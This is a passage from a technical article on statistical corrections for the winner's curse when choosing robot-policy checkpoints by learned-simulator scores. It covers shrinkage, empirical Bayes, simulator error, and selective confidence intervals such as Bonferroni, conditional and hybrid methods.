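The developer must also use all the results for each checkpoint. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) write that a company testing product changes needs an adjustment beyond shrinkage if it tests one change repeatedly and keeps only the favorable results, but not if it tests many different changes and launches the successful ones. Suppose a developer tests one checkpoint ten times in a perfect simulator and keeps only the best result. If the checkpoint's true rate is 60%, that result averages 70.7%, and shrinkage would lower it only to 63.7%.

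### Unequal numbers of rollouts

Shrinkage changes neither the order nor the regret when all checkpoints have the same number of rollouts and share one group average. If the numbers of rollouts differ, it can change the winner, as in the earlier comparison of checkpoints with 20 and 200 rollouts. The table shows the score a checkpoint would need to match the winner's corrected 64.7% in the running example.

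| Rollouts | Reliability | Score needed for a corrected 64.7% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.09 | impossible |
| 20 | 0.15 | 92.1% |
| 50 | 0.26 | 78.5% |
| 200 | 0.40 | 71.7% |
| Unlimited | 0.50 | 69.4% |

Even ten successes in ten rollouts would shrink to 63.4%. Simulator error keeps the reliability from rising above 0.50.

### Estimating the spread from the scores

A developer doesn't know *m* or τ in advance. Empirical Bayes methods estimate them from the whole group's scores and then apply the formula to each score. Walters (2024), in *Empirical Bayes Methods in Labor Economics*, describes three steps, using examples such as the effect of individual schools on test results:

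1. Estimate each unit's value and its standard error.
2. Estimate the distribution of true values across units. In the normal model, the mean is the average of the estimates, and the variance is the variance of the estimates minus their average squared standard error.
3. Shrink each estimate using that distribution.

The second step subtracts the noise variance because noise makes the units look more different than they are. For the 20 checkpoints, the variance of the scores is typically about 98 and the noise variance is 48, leaving 50. The estimated reliability is therefore 50/98, or 0.51, and the winner's corrected score is 69.4%.

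Twenty scores give only a rough estimate of the reliability. The standard error of their variance is about a third of its value, so estimates between 0.27 and 0.63 would be unremarkable. In about 3% of groups, the scores would vary less than expected from noise alone. The estimated spread of the true scores would then be zero, and every checkpoint would receive the group average.

### Simulator error looks like skill

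The corrected 69.4% is still 4.7 points above the winner's true success rate. The subtraction removed rollout noise, but the remaining variance of 50 is half skill and half simulator error. A checkpoint that the simulator consistently overrates looks just like a better one. A fresh test in the same simulator also averages 69.4%, because it has the same simulator error.

The developer can't tell from the scores how much of the variance of 50 comes from real differences between policies and how much from simulator error. A group with a spread of 5 points and a simulator error of 5 points produces the same distribution of scores as a group with a spread of 7.1 points and no simulator error, however many rollouts the developer runs. The next table shows several simulators that would all give a top score of 78.5%.

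| Simulator error (standard deviation) | Correct reliability | Winner's expected true success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0.51 | 69.4% |
| 2 points | 0.47 | 68.7% |
| 4 points | 0.35 | 66.4% |
| 5 points | 0.26 | 64.7% |
| 6 points | 0.14 | 62.6% |
| 7 points | 0.01 | 60.2% |

This mistake can lead to choosing the worse policy. If the existing policy succeeds 68% of the time, a corrected score of 69.4% favors switching to the new checkpoint, but the switch would lower the success rate by 3.3 points on average. Across all 20 checkpoints, the scores corrected with a reliability of 0.51 have a typical error of 5.0 points, compared with 8.5 points for the raw scores, but they are no more accurate than giving every checkpoint the group average.

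Running more rollouts makes the correction worse, because as sampling noise disappears, the estimated reliability approaches 1 and the method shrinks the scores less and less. With 1,000 rollouts per policy, it would lower the top score only from 73.5% to 72.9%, although the winner's true rate would be 66.4%.

### What past real trials can supply

The missing variance has to come from real outcomes. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* notes that earlier work on robot simulators similarly concluded that researchers should check a simulator's usefulness with paired simulated and real measurements rather than assume it from realistic images.

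Suppose a team has run several earlier policies both in the simulator and on the robot. For each policy, the gap between the simulated and real success rates contains the simulator error, the simulated noise and the real noise. If these are independent, then

simulator-error variance = variance of the gaps − simulated noise variance − real noise variance

The average gap also estimates any offset that all policies share. Walters uses the same calculation for schools. Ratings based on ordinary enrollment data are precise but may be biased because different schools attract different students, whereas ratings based on random admission lotteries are unbiased but noisy. If the bias differs between schools, the gaps between the two ratings vary more than they would by chance alone. When both measurements share some noise, for example because they start from the same scenes, the formula must add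 back twice the covariance of that noise.

The estimate needs many real rollouts. The table assumes 1,000 simulated rollouts per earlier policy and a true simulator-error variance of 25.

| Earlier policies | Real rollouts for each | Estimated variance, with standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 50 | 25 ± 40 |
| 20 | 50 | 25 ± 24 |
| 20 | 200 | 25 ± 13 |
| 40 | 100 | 25 ± 12 |

*RoboWorld* compares eight policies with a real-robot leaderboard. With so few, the estimate would be almost useless for this purpose. The last two rows each require 4,000 real rollouts, or 160 hours of human work at the pace of the OpenVLA evaluation. Even then, if the estimate were off by one standard error, the winner's corrected score would move to about 62% or 67%. The method makes sense mainly for teams that already have such records and can reuse them for many selections.

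If the earlier policies closely resemble the current candidates, regressing their real success rates on their simulated scores is more efficient. The slope estimates the reliability directly, and noise in the real results makes this estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. With 20 checkpoints from an earlier run and 50 real rollouts of each, the slope in the running example would be 0.26 with a standard error of 0.18.

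A slope estimated from a varied set of policies doesn't apply to a set of similar checkpoints. If the earlier policies had a spread of 20 points, the slope would be 0.85 and the winner's corrected score would be 75.6%, almost 11 points too high. In that case, the developer should take only the simulator-error variance from the earlier policies and estimate the spread from the current scores.

A team can also measure the simulator's error on the winner. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) introduces SureSim, which combines a few paired real and simulated trials with many simulated ones. It builds on prediction-powered inference, a method for using a model's predictions without assuming they are right. Its simplest estimate is the average simulated result over many scenes plus the average real-minus-simulated gap over the paired scenes. Adding this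 gap removes the simulator's average error on that policy.

This simple form improves on the real trials alone only if real and simulated outcomes on the same scene agree well enough. When the real and simulated success rates are equal, the correlation between outcomes across scenes must exceed 0.5. Below that, the gaps between real and simulated outcomes are noisier than the real outcomes themselves, and more simulation doesn't reduce that noise.

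### The procedure in full

The complete correction for a list of checkpoints has seven steps:

1. Record each checkpoint's successes and rollouts. Set aside runs that clearly failed.
2. Calculate the average score *m* and the variance of the scores.
3. Calculate each checkpoint's noise variance as m(1 − m)/n, where *n* is its number of rollouts.
4. Take the simulator-error variance and the average offset from earlier pairs of simulated and real results.
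5. Subtract the average noise variance and the simulator-error variance from the variance of the scores. The remainder is τ², or zero if it is negative.
6. Divide τ² by the sum of τ², the simulator-error variance and the checkpoint's noise variance to get its reliability.
7. Multiply the checkpoint's lead over *m* by its reliability, add *m* and subtract the offset. Keep the checkpoint with the highest result.

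In the running example, step 5 gives 98 − 48 − 25 = 25, and step 7 gives 64.7% for the winner. If τ² is zero, all corrected scores are equal, but the developer can still use the raw scores to choose among checkpoints with the same number of rollouts. A developer without earlier real results can repeat steps 5 to 7 for several plausible simulator errors and report the range.

The corrected scores understate how much the checkpoints differ. In the running example, the corrected scores have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, half the true spread. Walters recommends using the estimate of the true spread to describe the group instead.

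### The James–Stein guarantee

The normal model is only an approximation, but shrinkage has a guarantee that doesn't depend on it. James and Stein proved in 1961 that shrinking at least three scores towards any fixed value μ reduces their expected total squared error, whatever the true values are. Their estimator multiplies each score's distance from μ by

1 − (N − 2)σ² / (sum of the squared distances from μ)

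Scores far from μ make the sum large and the shrinkage small, so a poor choice of μ does little harm. The 2 compensates for uncertainty in the estimated spread. Without it, the formula would shrink too much on average. Walters reports that the result surprised statisticians and that some of them resisted it.

The theorem assumes unbiased scores with normal noise of equal variance. A simulator's scores are unbiased estimates only of the success rate in that simulator over unlimited rollouts. In the running example, the James–Stein estimator would reduce the typical error in estimating that rate from 6.9 to 5.2 points, but it would not change simulator error.

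The guarantee also covers only the total error over the whole list, while a developer usually reports one checkpoint. Shrinkage can reduce the total and still leave the winner's score too high or too low. In the running example, even with the correct reliability, shrinkage increases the expected squared error for checkpoints whose true rates are more than 11 points from the average. Only about one in 38 checkpoints is that far from the average, but a real breakthrough would be among them, and shrinkage would score it too low.

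Efron and Morris tested James–Stein shrinkage on real baseball data of a similar size. They used the first 45 at-bats of 18 players in 1970 to predict their batting averages for the rest of the season, and shrinkage improved the predictions. *In-season prediction of batting averages* (Brown, 2008) later compared several methods on such data and found that the player's current average, without shrinkage, was the worst predictor in every situation tested.

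### Success counts

When scores are success rates, developers often calculate the noise from each checkpoint's own score. A checkpoint with 50 successes in 50 rollouts then appears to have no noise, so the normal formula leaves its perfect score unchanged. Step 3 avoids this by calculating the noise from the group average.

The beta-binomial model avoids it by working with counts. It describes the true success rates with a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with parameters α and β. After *s* successes in *n* rollouts, the corrected rate is

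(α + s) / (α + β + n)

Shrinking therefore amounts to adding α + β imaginary rollouts, α of them successful, to each checkpoint's results. With a perfect simulator, a mean of 60% and a spread of 5 points correspond to α = 57 and β = 38. A checkpoint with 39 successes in 50 rollouts (78%) then has an estimated success rate of (57 + 39)/(95 + 50), or 66.2%, the same as in the normal model.

R-bloggers' *Introducing the ebbr package for empirical Bayes estimation (using baseball statistics)* shows how to fit α and β by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the values that make the observed counts most probable. Counts from a simulator would again mix skill and simulator error. In the running example, fitting to those counts would give the group average the weight of only 47 imaginary rollouts, and the same checkpoint's estimate would be 69.3%.

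Variance Explained's *Understanding beta binomial regression (using baseball statistics)* points out that better players get more chances to bat, so a player with few at-bats is probably below average. One remedy is to let the expected batting average depend on the number of at-bats. A developer can do the same with rollouts if some checkpoints got more of them because they looked promising for a reason other than their simulated scores, such as low validation loss. This adjustment would be wrong if the developer stopped testing checkpoints only because of their poor simulated scores. The success counts already include those scores, so lowering the expected rate as well would count them twice.

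### Scores that are not bell-shaped

Failed training runs can inflate the estimate of the spread. Suppose 16 working checkpoints have true rates averaging 65%, while four failed ones average 20%. Each group has a spread of 5 points, and the simulator is perfect. The top score averages 80.1%. The failed runs increase the overall spread so much that the reliability appears to be 0.88, and the linear formula shrinks the top score only to 77.2%. Shrinking towards the average of the working checkpoints would give the correct 70.2%.

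Tweedie's formula handles such groups without sorting the checkpoints first. *Selection Bias Correction and Effect Size Estimation under Dependence* (2014) describes how Efron used it to correct for selection. If f(S) is the density of scores across the group, then

corrected score = S + v × (slope of log f at S)

Where higher scores are rarer, the slope is negative and the formula lowers the score. For a normal distribution, the slope is −(S − m)/(τ² + v), which gives the linear formula again. In the example with failed runs, the density near 80% depends almost entirely on the working checkpoints, so the formula gives 70.2%.

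The slope is hard to estimate because the winner lies at the edge of the distribution, where 20 checkpoints provide only one or two scores. Tweedie's formula therefore suits searches with hundreds or thousands of candidates. For shorter lists, removing obvious failures is more practical. The formula also needs the error variance *v*, so it can't correct for simulator error unless the developer already knows how large that error is.

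### Unlike policies, shared errors and shifted averages

Shrinking towards one average also makes little sense if the developer knows in advance that some candidates should be better. Walters shows how to shrink each estimate towards a prediction based on known characteristics. Suppose half the checkpoints in the running example come from a training recipe that averages 64% and half from one that averages 56%, with a spread of 3 points within each. A score of 78.5% would shrink to 65.6% for a checkpoint from the better recipe and to 58.5% for one from the worse recipe. Using separate averages can therefore change which checkpoint ranks first, even when all checkpoints have the same number of rollouts.

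Errors that checkpoints share have the opposite effect and make the formula shrink scores too much. Luck that affects all scores equally doesn't make them differ, so subtracting the full noise variance removes too much. Suppose the simulator is perfect and shared scenes account for half the noise variance. The variance of the scores is then 49, and subtracting 48 leaves only 1. The formula would shrink a top score of 73.1% to 60.3%, although the winner's true rate is 66.7%. *Selection Bias Correction and Effect Size Estimation under Dependence* notes that Efron's method also assumes independent estimates.

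The developer can avoid this error by measuring noise from differences between checkpoints. For each pair tested on the same scenes, the developer takes the difference in score on each scene, computes the variance of those differences, and divides it by twice the number of scenes. This estimates the noise variance that the two checkpoints don't share. Related checkpoints also have similar true rates, so 20 checkpoints from four runs provide less information about the spread of true rates than 20 independent ones.

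Any offset in the group average carries over in full to the corrected score. If the simulator adds six points to every policy, the winner's corrected score is six points too high. In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026), policies scored slightly higher in the simulator than on the robot from the same starting positions. Comparing simulator and real scores for eight earlier policies, with 50 real rollouts each, would estimate such an offset with a standard error of about 3 points, so even a small set of paired scores is useful.

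When a simulator understates the differences between policies, their scores may need to be moved away from the group average instead of towards it. If the simulator halves every true difference and makes no other error, the developer should double each policy's distance from the average once the noise is negligible. A multiplier estimated from simulated scores alone can never exceed 1, but one estimated by regressing real results on simulated scores for the same policies can.

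### Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage at Meta

The most recent large test of shrinkage comes from online experiments, in which a company shows a changed product to a random group of users and compares them with everyone else. Mudd and colleagues developed Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage for this setting at Meta. It responds to the worry that one common reliability undervalues rare large successes, by giving each experiment its own assumed spread. If *d* is the estimate's distance from the expected average, the method replaces τ² with

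(d² + τ²) / 4

This method pulls estimates towards the group average more strongly than ordinary shrinkage does when they lie within 1.7 spreads of it, and less strongly when they lie further away. In a revised version of the paper, Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) prove that the correction approaches zero as an estimate becomes extreme.

Simulated experiments compared hybrid shrinkage with ordinary shrinkage and unadjusted estimates. Ordinary shrinkage did best when the normal model was exactly right. It did much worse when the assumed average was wrong or when a few true effects were very large, and in the most extreme cases with a few very large effects, it was worse than no adjustment. Hybrid shrinkage had lower error than the unadjusted estimates in all these tests.

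The researchers then took 167 real experiments that Meta had repeated on new samples and measured how far each method's estimates were from the results of the repeats.

| Method | Average absolute error (× 1,000) | Coverage of 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 1.280 | 92% |
| Ordinary shrinkage | 1.121 | 91% |
| Hybrid shrinkage | 1.012 | 91% |

Ordinary shrinkage reduced the error by 12% and hybrid shrinkage by 21%. The repeated results are also noisy, so even a perfect method would not reduce the error to zero. The unadjusted intervals already had good coverage, which suggests that selection bias was modest in this set. The experiments are therefore better evidence that shrinkage improves accuracy than that it corrects a severe winner's curse.

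Shrinkage is easier to apply and check in online experiments than in learned simulators. Random assignment makes each estimate unbiased, and repeating the experiment measures the same real effect. Repeating a simulated test would reproduce the simulator's error and make a bad correction look accurate. Meta also has a large archive of past experiments for estimating the spread of effects. Zero is a natural guess for the average effect of a small product change, but there is no similar guess for the average score of a new group of checkpoints.

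Leaving extreme results almost unchanged is riskier in a learned simulator than in a randomized experiment, because a result too large to be luck is probably a real effect in an experiment but may come from a flaw in the world model or the judge in a simulator. In the running example, hybrid shrinkage would give the winner 70.3% instead of 64.7%, even with the correct spread and error variances. A checkpoint that scored 98% by triggering a false-success flaw would have a corrected score of 91.7%, compared with 69.7% under ordinary shrinkage.

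## Confidence intervals that allow for the selection

Shrinkage is accurate only if the developer assumes the right amount of variation between policies. A 95% confidence interval doesn't need that assumption, because the method used to compute it gives intervals that contain the target in at least 95% of repeated tests, whatever the true success rates are. The target here is the winner's simulated success rate, meaning its success rate in the learned simulator over unlimited rollouts.

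The usual 95% interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For the winner in the running example, which scored 78.5% with a standard error of 6.9 points, this gives 64.9% to 92.1%. That interval is correct for a checkpoint that the developer picked before the test. Any one checkpoint has a 2.5% chance of scoring more than 1.96 standard errors above its true score, but the top scorer is the checkpoint most likely to have done so. If all 20 checkpoints were equally good, the interval would contain the winner's true score only when none of them scored that far above it, which has a probability of 0.975^20, or 60%. With 50 equally good checkpoints, the probability would be 28%. With two, it would still be 95%, because a winner's score is rarely far too low, which offsets the extra misses on the high side.

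In the running example, where the checkpoints differ, the usual interval contains the winner's simulated success rate about 80% of the time. It contains the winner's true success rate only about half the time, because it also doesn't account for simulator error.

### One margin for every candidate

The simplest fix is to widen the intervals until all 20 are probably right at once, so that the winner's is probably right too. The Bonferroni correction does this by dividing the permitted 5% chance of error equally among the checkpoints, so each bound has a 0.25% chance of being wrong. For a lower bound, the multiplier rises from 1.64 to 2.81 standard errors, and the winner's simulated success rate is at least 78.5 − 2.81 × 6.9, or about 59%. The average checkpoint's rate is 60%, so this bound does not show that the winner is better than a typical candidate.

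*Selective inference is easier with p-values* (Sood, 2024) uses Šidák's version, which replaces the division with a calculation that is exact for independent errors. Here it changes the bound by less than 0.1 points.

A two-sided simultaneous interval needs a larger multiplier. *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2024) gives 2.24 for two independent candidates, 2.8 for ten and 3.28 for 50. For 20 candidates the multiplier is about 3.02, and the interval runs from 58% to 99%.

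Simultaneous intervals remain valid however the developer made the choice. The developer could watch the videos, prefer the checkpoint with the smoothest motion and still quote its interval, as long as the count of 20 includes every variant the team tested and dropped. But the interval is just as wide even when the winner is 20 points ahead and luck probably had little to do with the choice.

### Conditioning on the win

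Conditional inference uses the winner's lead over the runner-up. Andrews and colleagues ask what scores a checkpoint could have had, given that it won. When the checkpoints' errors are independent, the reasoning has four steps.

1. Call the winner's unknown simulated success rate μ. Without selection, its score would follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ.
2. Hold the other 19 scores fixed, and call the runner-up's score R. If the winner had scored below R, it would not have won. Its score therefore follows the same bell curve with everything below R cut off.
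3. For any trial value of μ, calculate the chance that this truncated curve gives a score at least as high as the observed score S:

   chance = [1 − Φ((S − μ)/σ)] / [1 − Φ((R − μ)/σ)]

4. Find the μ that makes this chance 50%. This is the median-unbiased estimate, which is equally likely to be too high or too low over repeated tests. The values of μ that make the chance 2.5% and 97.5% are the ends of the 95% interval.

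Suppose the runner-up scored 74%, which is about average for the running example. A checkpoint with a simulated success rate of 73.5% would score at least 74% in 47% of tests and at least 78.5% in 24%. The second figure is about half the first, so the median-unbiased estimate is 73.5%.

The next table keeps the winner's score at 78.5% and changes only the runner-up's. Its last column uses the hybrid method, explained below.

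| Runner-up's score | Median-unbiased estimate | Conditional 95% interval | Hybrid 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58.5% | 78.5% | 64% to 92% | 64% to 92% |
| 68.5% | 77.7% | 58% to 92% | 58% to 92% |
| 74.0% | 73.5% | 38% to 91% | 54% to 92% |
| 76.5% | 63.4% | below 0% to 90% | 53% to 90% |

The method makes almost no correction when the winner is far ahead, but when the lead is one success in 50 (two points), the estimate falls by 15 points and the interval includes nearly every possible success rate. In the running example, the top two scores will be within two points of each other about a third of the time.

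### Why close races give such long intervals

Sood explains the long intervals by a ratio of two probabilities. The one-sided 95% lower bound is the success rate at which a score as high as the winner's would be 20 times rarer than a score as high as the runner-up's. When the two scores are close, only a very low success rate makes their probabilities differ that much. With the winner at 78.5% and the runner-up at 74%, the bound is 46%. A checkpoint with that success rate would score at least 74% about once in 44,000 tests and at least 78.5% about once in 890,000. Both events are extremely unlikely, but the conditional method uses only the ratio of their probabilities.

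Hoff and Tokdar (2025) proved in *Selective and marginal selective inference for exceptional groups* that, under the normal model, every interval that guarantees its coverage separately for each possible winner has infinite expected width. A robot policy's success rate must lie between 0 and 1, so its interval can't be infinitely wide, but it sometimes covers almost that whole range.

For a developer who only wants a lower bound, the Bonferroni figure of 59% is often better. The conditional bound is higher only if the winner leads by more than about eight points, which happens in roughly one test in six. Sood says more generally that the conditional method beats the simultaneous one only when some of the other candidates are clearly poor.

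### The hybrid method

Andrews and colleagues combine the two approaches to limit how low the interval can reach. They allocate a tenth of the permitted error, 0.5%, to a very wide simultaneous interval, which starts at 53% in the running example. They then repeat the conditional calculation assuming that the simulated success rate lies inside that interval, and tighten the error level slightly to allow for the chance that it doesn't. This rules out extremely unlikely success rates, so the lower end can't drop below 53%. The matching hybrid estimate is almost median-unbiased, with a chance of overestimation between 49.75% and 50.25%.

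*A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) objects that the hybrid interval never quite shrinks to the usual one, even when the winner is obvious. The difference is small, since the hybrid's half-width is then at most 2.0025 standard errors instead of 1.96. *Infer-and-widen, or not?* (2024) compared the hybrid with locally simultaneous intervals, another attempt to avoid the needless width of simultaneous intervals, and found the hybrid narrower on average in every simulated setting. But Sood argues that the hybrid can't do much better than splitting the error allowance between a conditional and a simultaneous bound and taking the better of the two.

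Correcting for selection may barely change the winner's estimate if the winner is far ahead, as happened in JOBSTART, a US trial of job training at 13 sites. The San Jose site raised participants' earnings by more than $6,500 over two years, while the other 12 sites had no statistically significant effect. A later attempt to copy the San Jose program at 12 new sites found an average loss of $1,135. In simulations based on the trial, Andrews and colleagues found that the winning site's estimate was too high nearly 90% of the time and that the usual 95% interval covered the truth less than 82% of the time. But when they corrected the actual San Jose estimate, it changed by at most $3 because that site was so far ahead. Even allowing for noise in the second study, the winner's curse could not explain the failure to replicate.

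A robotics team could run the same check when a winning checkpoint performs worse than expected on hardware. If its real success rate is lower than selection and chance can explain, simulator error is the more likely cause.

The second case, choosing neighborhoods where children from poor families later earn more, had many close candidates. Averaged over 50 US regions, the uncorrected estimate of the gain was 12.3 percentile points of adult income, with an interval 1.1 points wide. The hybrid estimate was 10.3, with an interval 3.6 points wide, and the conditional estimate was 8.2, with an interval 21.5 points wide. In simulations of this problem, intervals from normal-model shrinkage covered the truth too rarely, between 1% and just over 80% of the time depending on the region, partly because the distribution of true values was not bell-shaped.

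Selection distorts the rest of a ranking too. Andrews, Bowen and colleagues point out in *Inference for Losers* (2022) that low-ranked entries in a league table are biased downward, and they provide corrected intervals for those ranks. In the running example, rollout noise makes the lowest of the 20 scores 9.1 points too low on average and the highest 9.1 points too high.

### Right on average, or right for this winner

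Statisticians disagree about which kind of coverage a corrected interval should have. Simultaneous and hybrid intervals have unconditional coverage, meaning they contain the winner's true score in 95% of all tests, regardless of which checkpoint wins each one. Conditional intervals contain it in 95% of the tests that checkpoint 7 wins, and likewise for every other checkpoint.

In their review *Inference conditional on selection*, Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026) argue for the stronger guarantee, which is that intervals should keep their coverage given which candidate won. They simulated a group in which one candidate was truly better than all the others by four standard deviations of the noise. Bonferroni intervals with a 90% target covered the winner's true value 98.3% of the time overall, but only 81.1% of the time when the wrong candidate won. In those cases, the usual uncorrected intervals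 missed the winner's true value every time.

Andrews and colleagues recommend unconditional coverage by default, because conditional coverage, though a stronger guarantee, makes intervals much longer. Their recommendation seems right for 20 checkpoints of one training run. The developer has no particular interest in coverage among only the tests that checkpoint 7 happens to win, and an interval from 38% to 91% is little help in deciding whether to release the checkpoint.

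Averaging over the possible winners makes no sense when only one of them would have been reported. Hoff and Tokdar describe an "underdog", a new option that gets an interval only if it beats an established group. A team is in this position if it publishes a result for its new architecture only when that architecture outscores the old ones.

### Adding a little randomness to the choice

Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, keep the stronger promise but change how the developer picks the winner. Instead of always taking the top score, the developer draws a checkpoint at random, with probability proportional to

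exp(score / (t × standard deviation of the scores))

When *t* is small, the top scorer is almost certain to be chosen. Randomness helps because it removes the sharp cut-off at the runner-up's score. This checkpoint could still have been chosen with a slightly lower score, though with lower probability, so a narrow win no longer leaves so much doubt about its success rate.

The developer sets *t* by deciding how much score to risk. If *t* is q/ln N, the average loss compared with taking the top score is at most *q* standard deviations of the scores. With 20 checkpoints and q = 0.3, that limit is three points of score. A checkpoint two points behind the leader is then about one seventh as likely to be drawn as the leader, and one 4.5 points behind is about one ninetieth as likely. In the running example, only about a quarter of a score difference reflects skill, so the average loss in true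 success rate would be at most 0.8 points, and probably much less.

In the paper's first simulation, the ordinary conditional intervals were about six times as long as the randomized ones, and the randomized choice was nearly as good as picking the top scores. The method also extends to success-or-failure outcomes and to model leaderboards. It requires the developer to accept the first draw, because drawing again until the favorite comes up would bring back the sharp cut-off, and the interval would not allow for it.

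### Ranking by lower bounds

Some developers rank candidates by a lower confidence bound instead of the raw score. If every checkpoint has the same number of rollouts, this subtracts the same margin from each and leaves the order unchanged. If the numbers differ, it penalizes policies with fewer rollouts. Shrinkage does too, but it can produce a different ranking. The next table assumes a perfect simulator, a group average of 60% and a spread of 5 points.

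| Checkpoint | Score | Rollouts | One-sided 95% lower bound | Shrunken score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85% | 20 | 67.0% | 64.3% |
| B | 68% | 200 | 62.3% | 65.4% |
| C | 62% | 20 | 44.0% | 60.3% |
| D | 58% | 200 | 52.3% | 58.6% |

A lower bound subtracts a margin that depends only on the number of rollouts. Shrinkage subtracts a fraction of a checkpoint's lead over the group, so it lowers A by 21 points but C by less than two, even though both had the same amount of testing. The lower bound ranks A first because it doesn't account for how rare a checkpoint as good as 85% would be in this group. It ranks C last, although C is probably a little better than D.

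The order also depends on the confidence level. With the Bonferroni multiplier for 20 candidates, A's bound drops to 54.3% and B's to 58.3%, so B moves ahead of A.

Shrunken scores are the better guide if the developer wants the highest expected success rate and can estimate the spread. Lower bounds suit a developer who must show that a policy exceeds some minimum, or who cannot estimate the spread. Lower bounds favor caution. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2025) found the same effect in rules that assign treatments to people. The rule with the most statistically secure improvement stayed close to existing practice and gained little, and every further increase in expected gain made the improvement harder to prove.

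Picking the checkpoint with the highest lower bound is also a selection, so separate 95% bounds are no longer valid afterwards, though Bonferroni bounds are. Andrews and colleagues warn that a developer who switches to a different checkpoint because of their corrected estimates has changed the selection rule and needs a new correction.

### Choosing well and reporting accurately

These corrections mostly help a developer report the winner's success rate. Raw scores usually remain the best guide for choosing the winner. *Valuing Winners*, by Berman and colleagues, compares methods for both aims in simulated experiments with two options and up to 50 observations of each, repeating every set-up 20,000 times. It measures the gap between the options in standard deviations of a single outcome. For a success rate near 60%, one standard deviation is 49 percentage points, so the smallest nonzero gap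 in the paper's table, 0.2, is about 10 points, and its large gap of 0.8 is about 39.

| Aim | Equal options | Gap of 0.2 to 0.5 | Gap of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the best option | makes no difference | raw scores | raw scores |
| Estimating the winner's value with least bias | cross-fitting | cross-fitting | raw scores |
| Interval with correct coverage | sample splitting | empirical likelihood or hybrid | usual interval |

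Cross-fitting splits the rollouts in half, picks a winner on each half, scores it on the other half and averages the two results. A developer should use this average only to report the winner's score, and should still choose the policy using all the data. In simulations modeled on a commercial testing platform, with up to ten options and mostly small or zero effects, cross-fitting had the least bias but shrinkage had the smallest squared error. Comparing checkpoints a few points apart is more like that setting than like the cases with large gaps in the table.

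Empirical likelihood builds an interval from the observed outcomes without assuming a bell curve, and Berman and colleagues' version uses a different critical value when the leading options are too close to separate. The method suits rollouts because each one is a success or a failure. In small samples of such data, the hybrid and sample-splitting intervals covered the truth less often than they should, while empirical likelihood's coverage stayed close to 95%. But its theoretical guarantee is weaker. For any fixed gap between options, coverage becomes correct with enough data, but at any given sample size it might still be wrong for some near-tie. Andrews and colleagues prove that the coverage of their intervals is correct for all gaps at once in large samples, and they advise caution about corrections without such a proof.

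### The error these intervals leave out

All of these intervals describe the success rate inside the simulator, so they leave out simulator error. With 1,000 rollouts per checkpoint, the Bonferroni lower bound in the running example averages 69.2%, and the winner's true success rate would fall below the bound in about three tests out of four.

The developer therefore has to allow for simulator error separately. If earlier comparisons with real trials show that this error averages zero with a standard deviation of 5 points, the developer can add it to the rollout noise. With 50 rollouts per policy, the combined standard deviation is 8.5 points, and the Bonferroni lower bound on the winner's true success rate falls from 59% to 54.5%. This bound is only as reliable as the 5-point estimate, and a policy that triggers a rare flaw in the simulator could have a much larger error.

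The alternative is to run the winning policy on the robot. The ordinary interval is then valid because the new trials weren't used to select the policy. With 50 real rollouts, the one-sided lower bound would average about 54%, which is nearly the same as the bound from 1,000 simulated rollouts but requires no assumption about simulator error. At the pace of the OpenVLA evaluation, the 50 rollouts would take two hours of human work.
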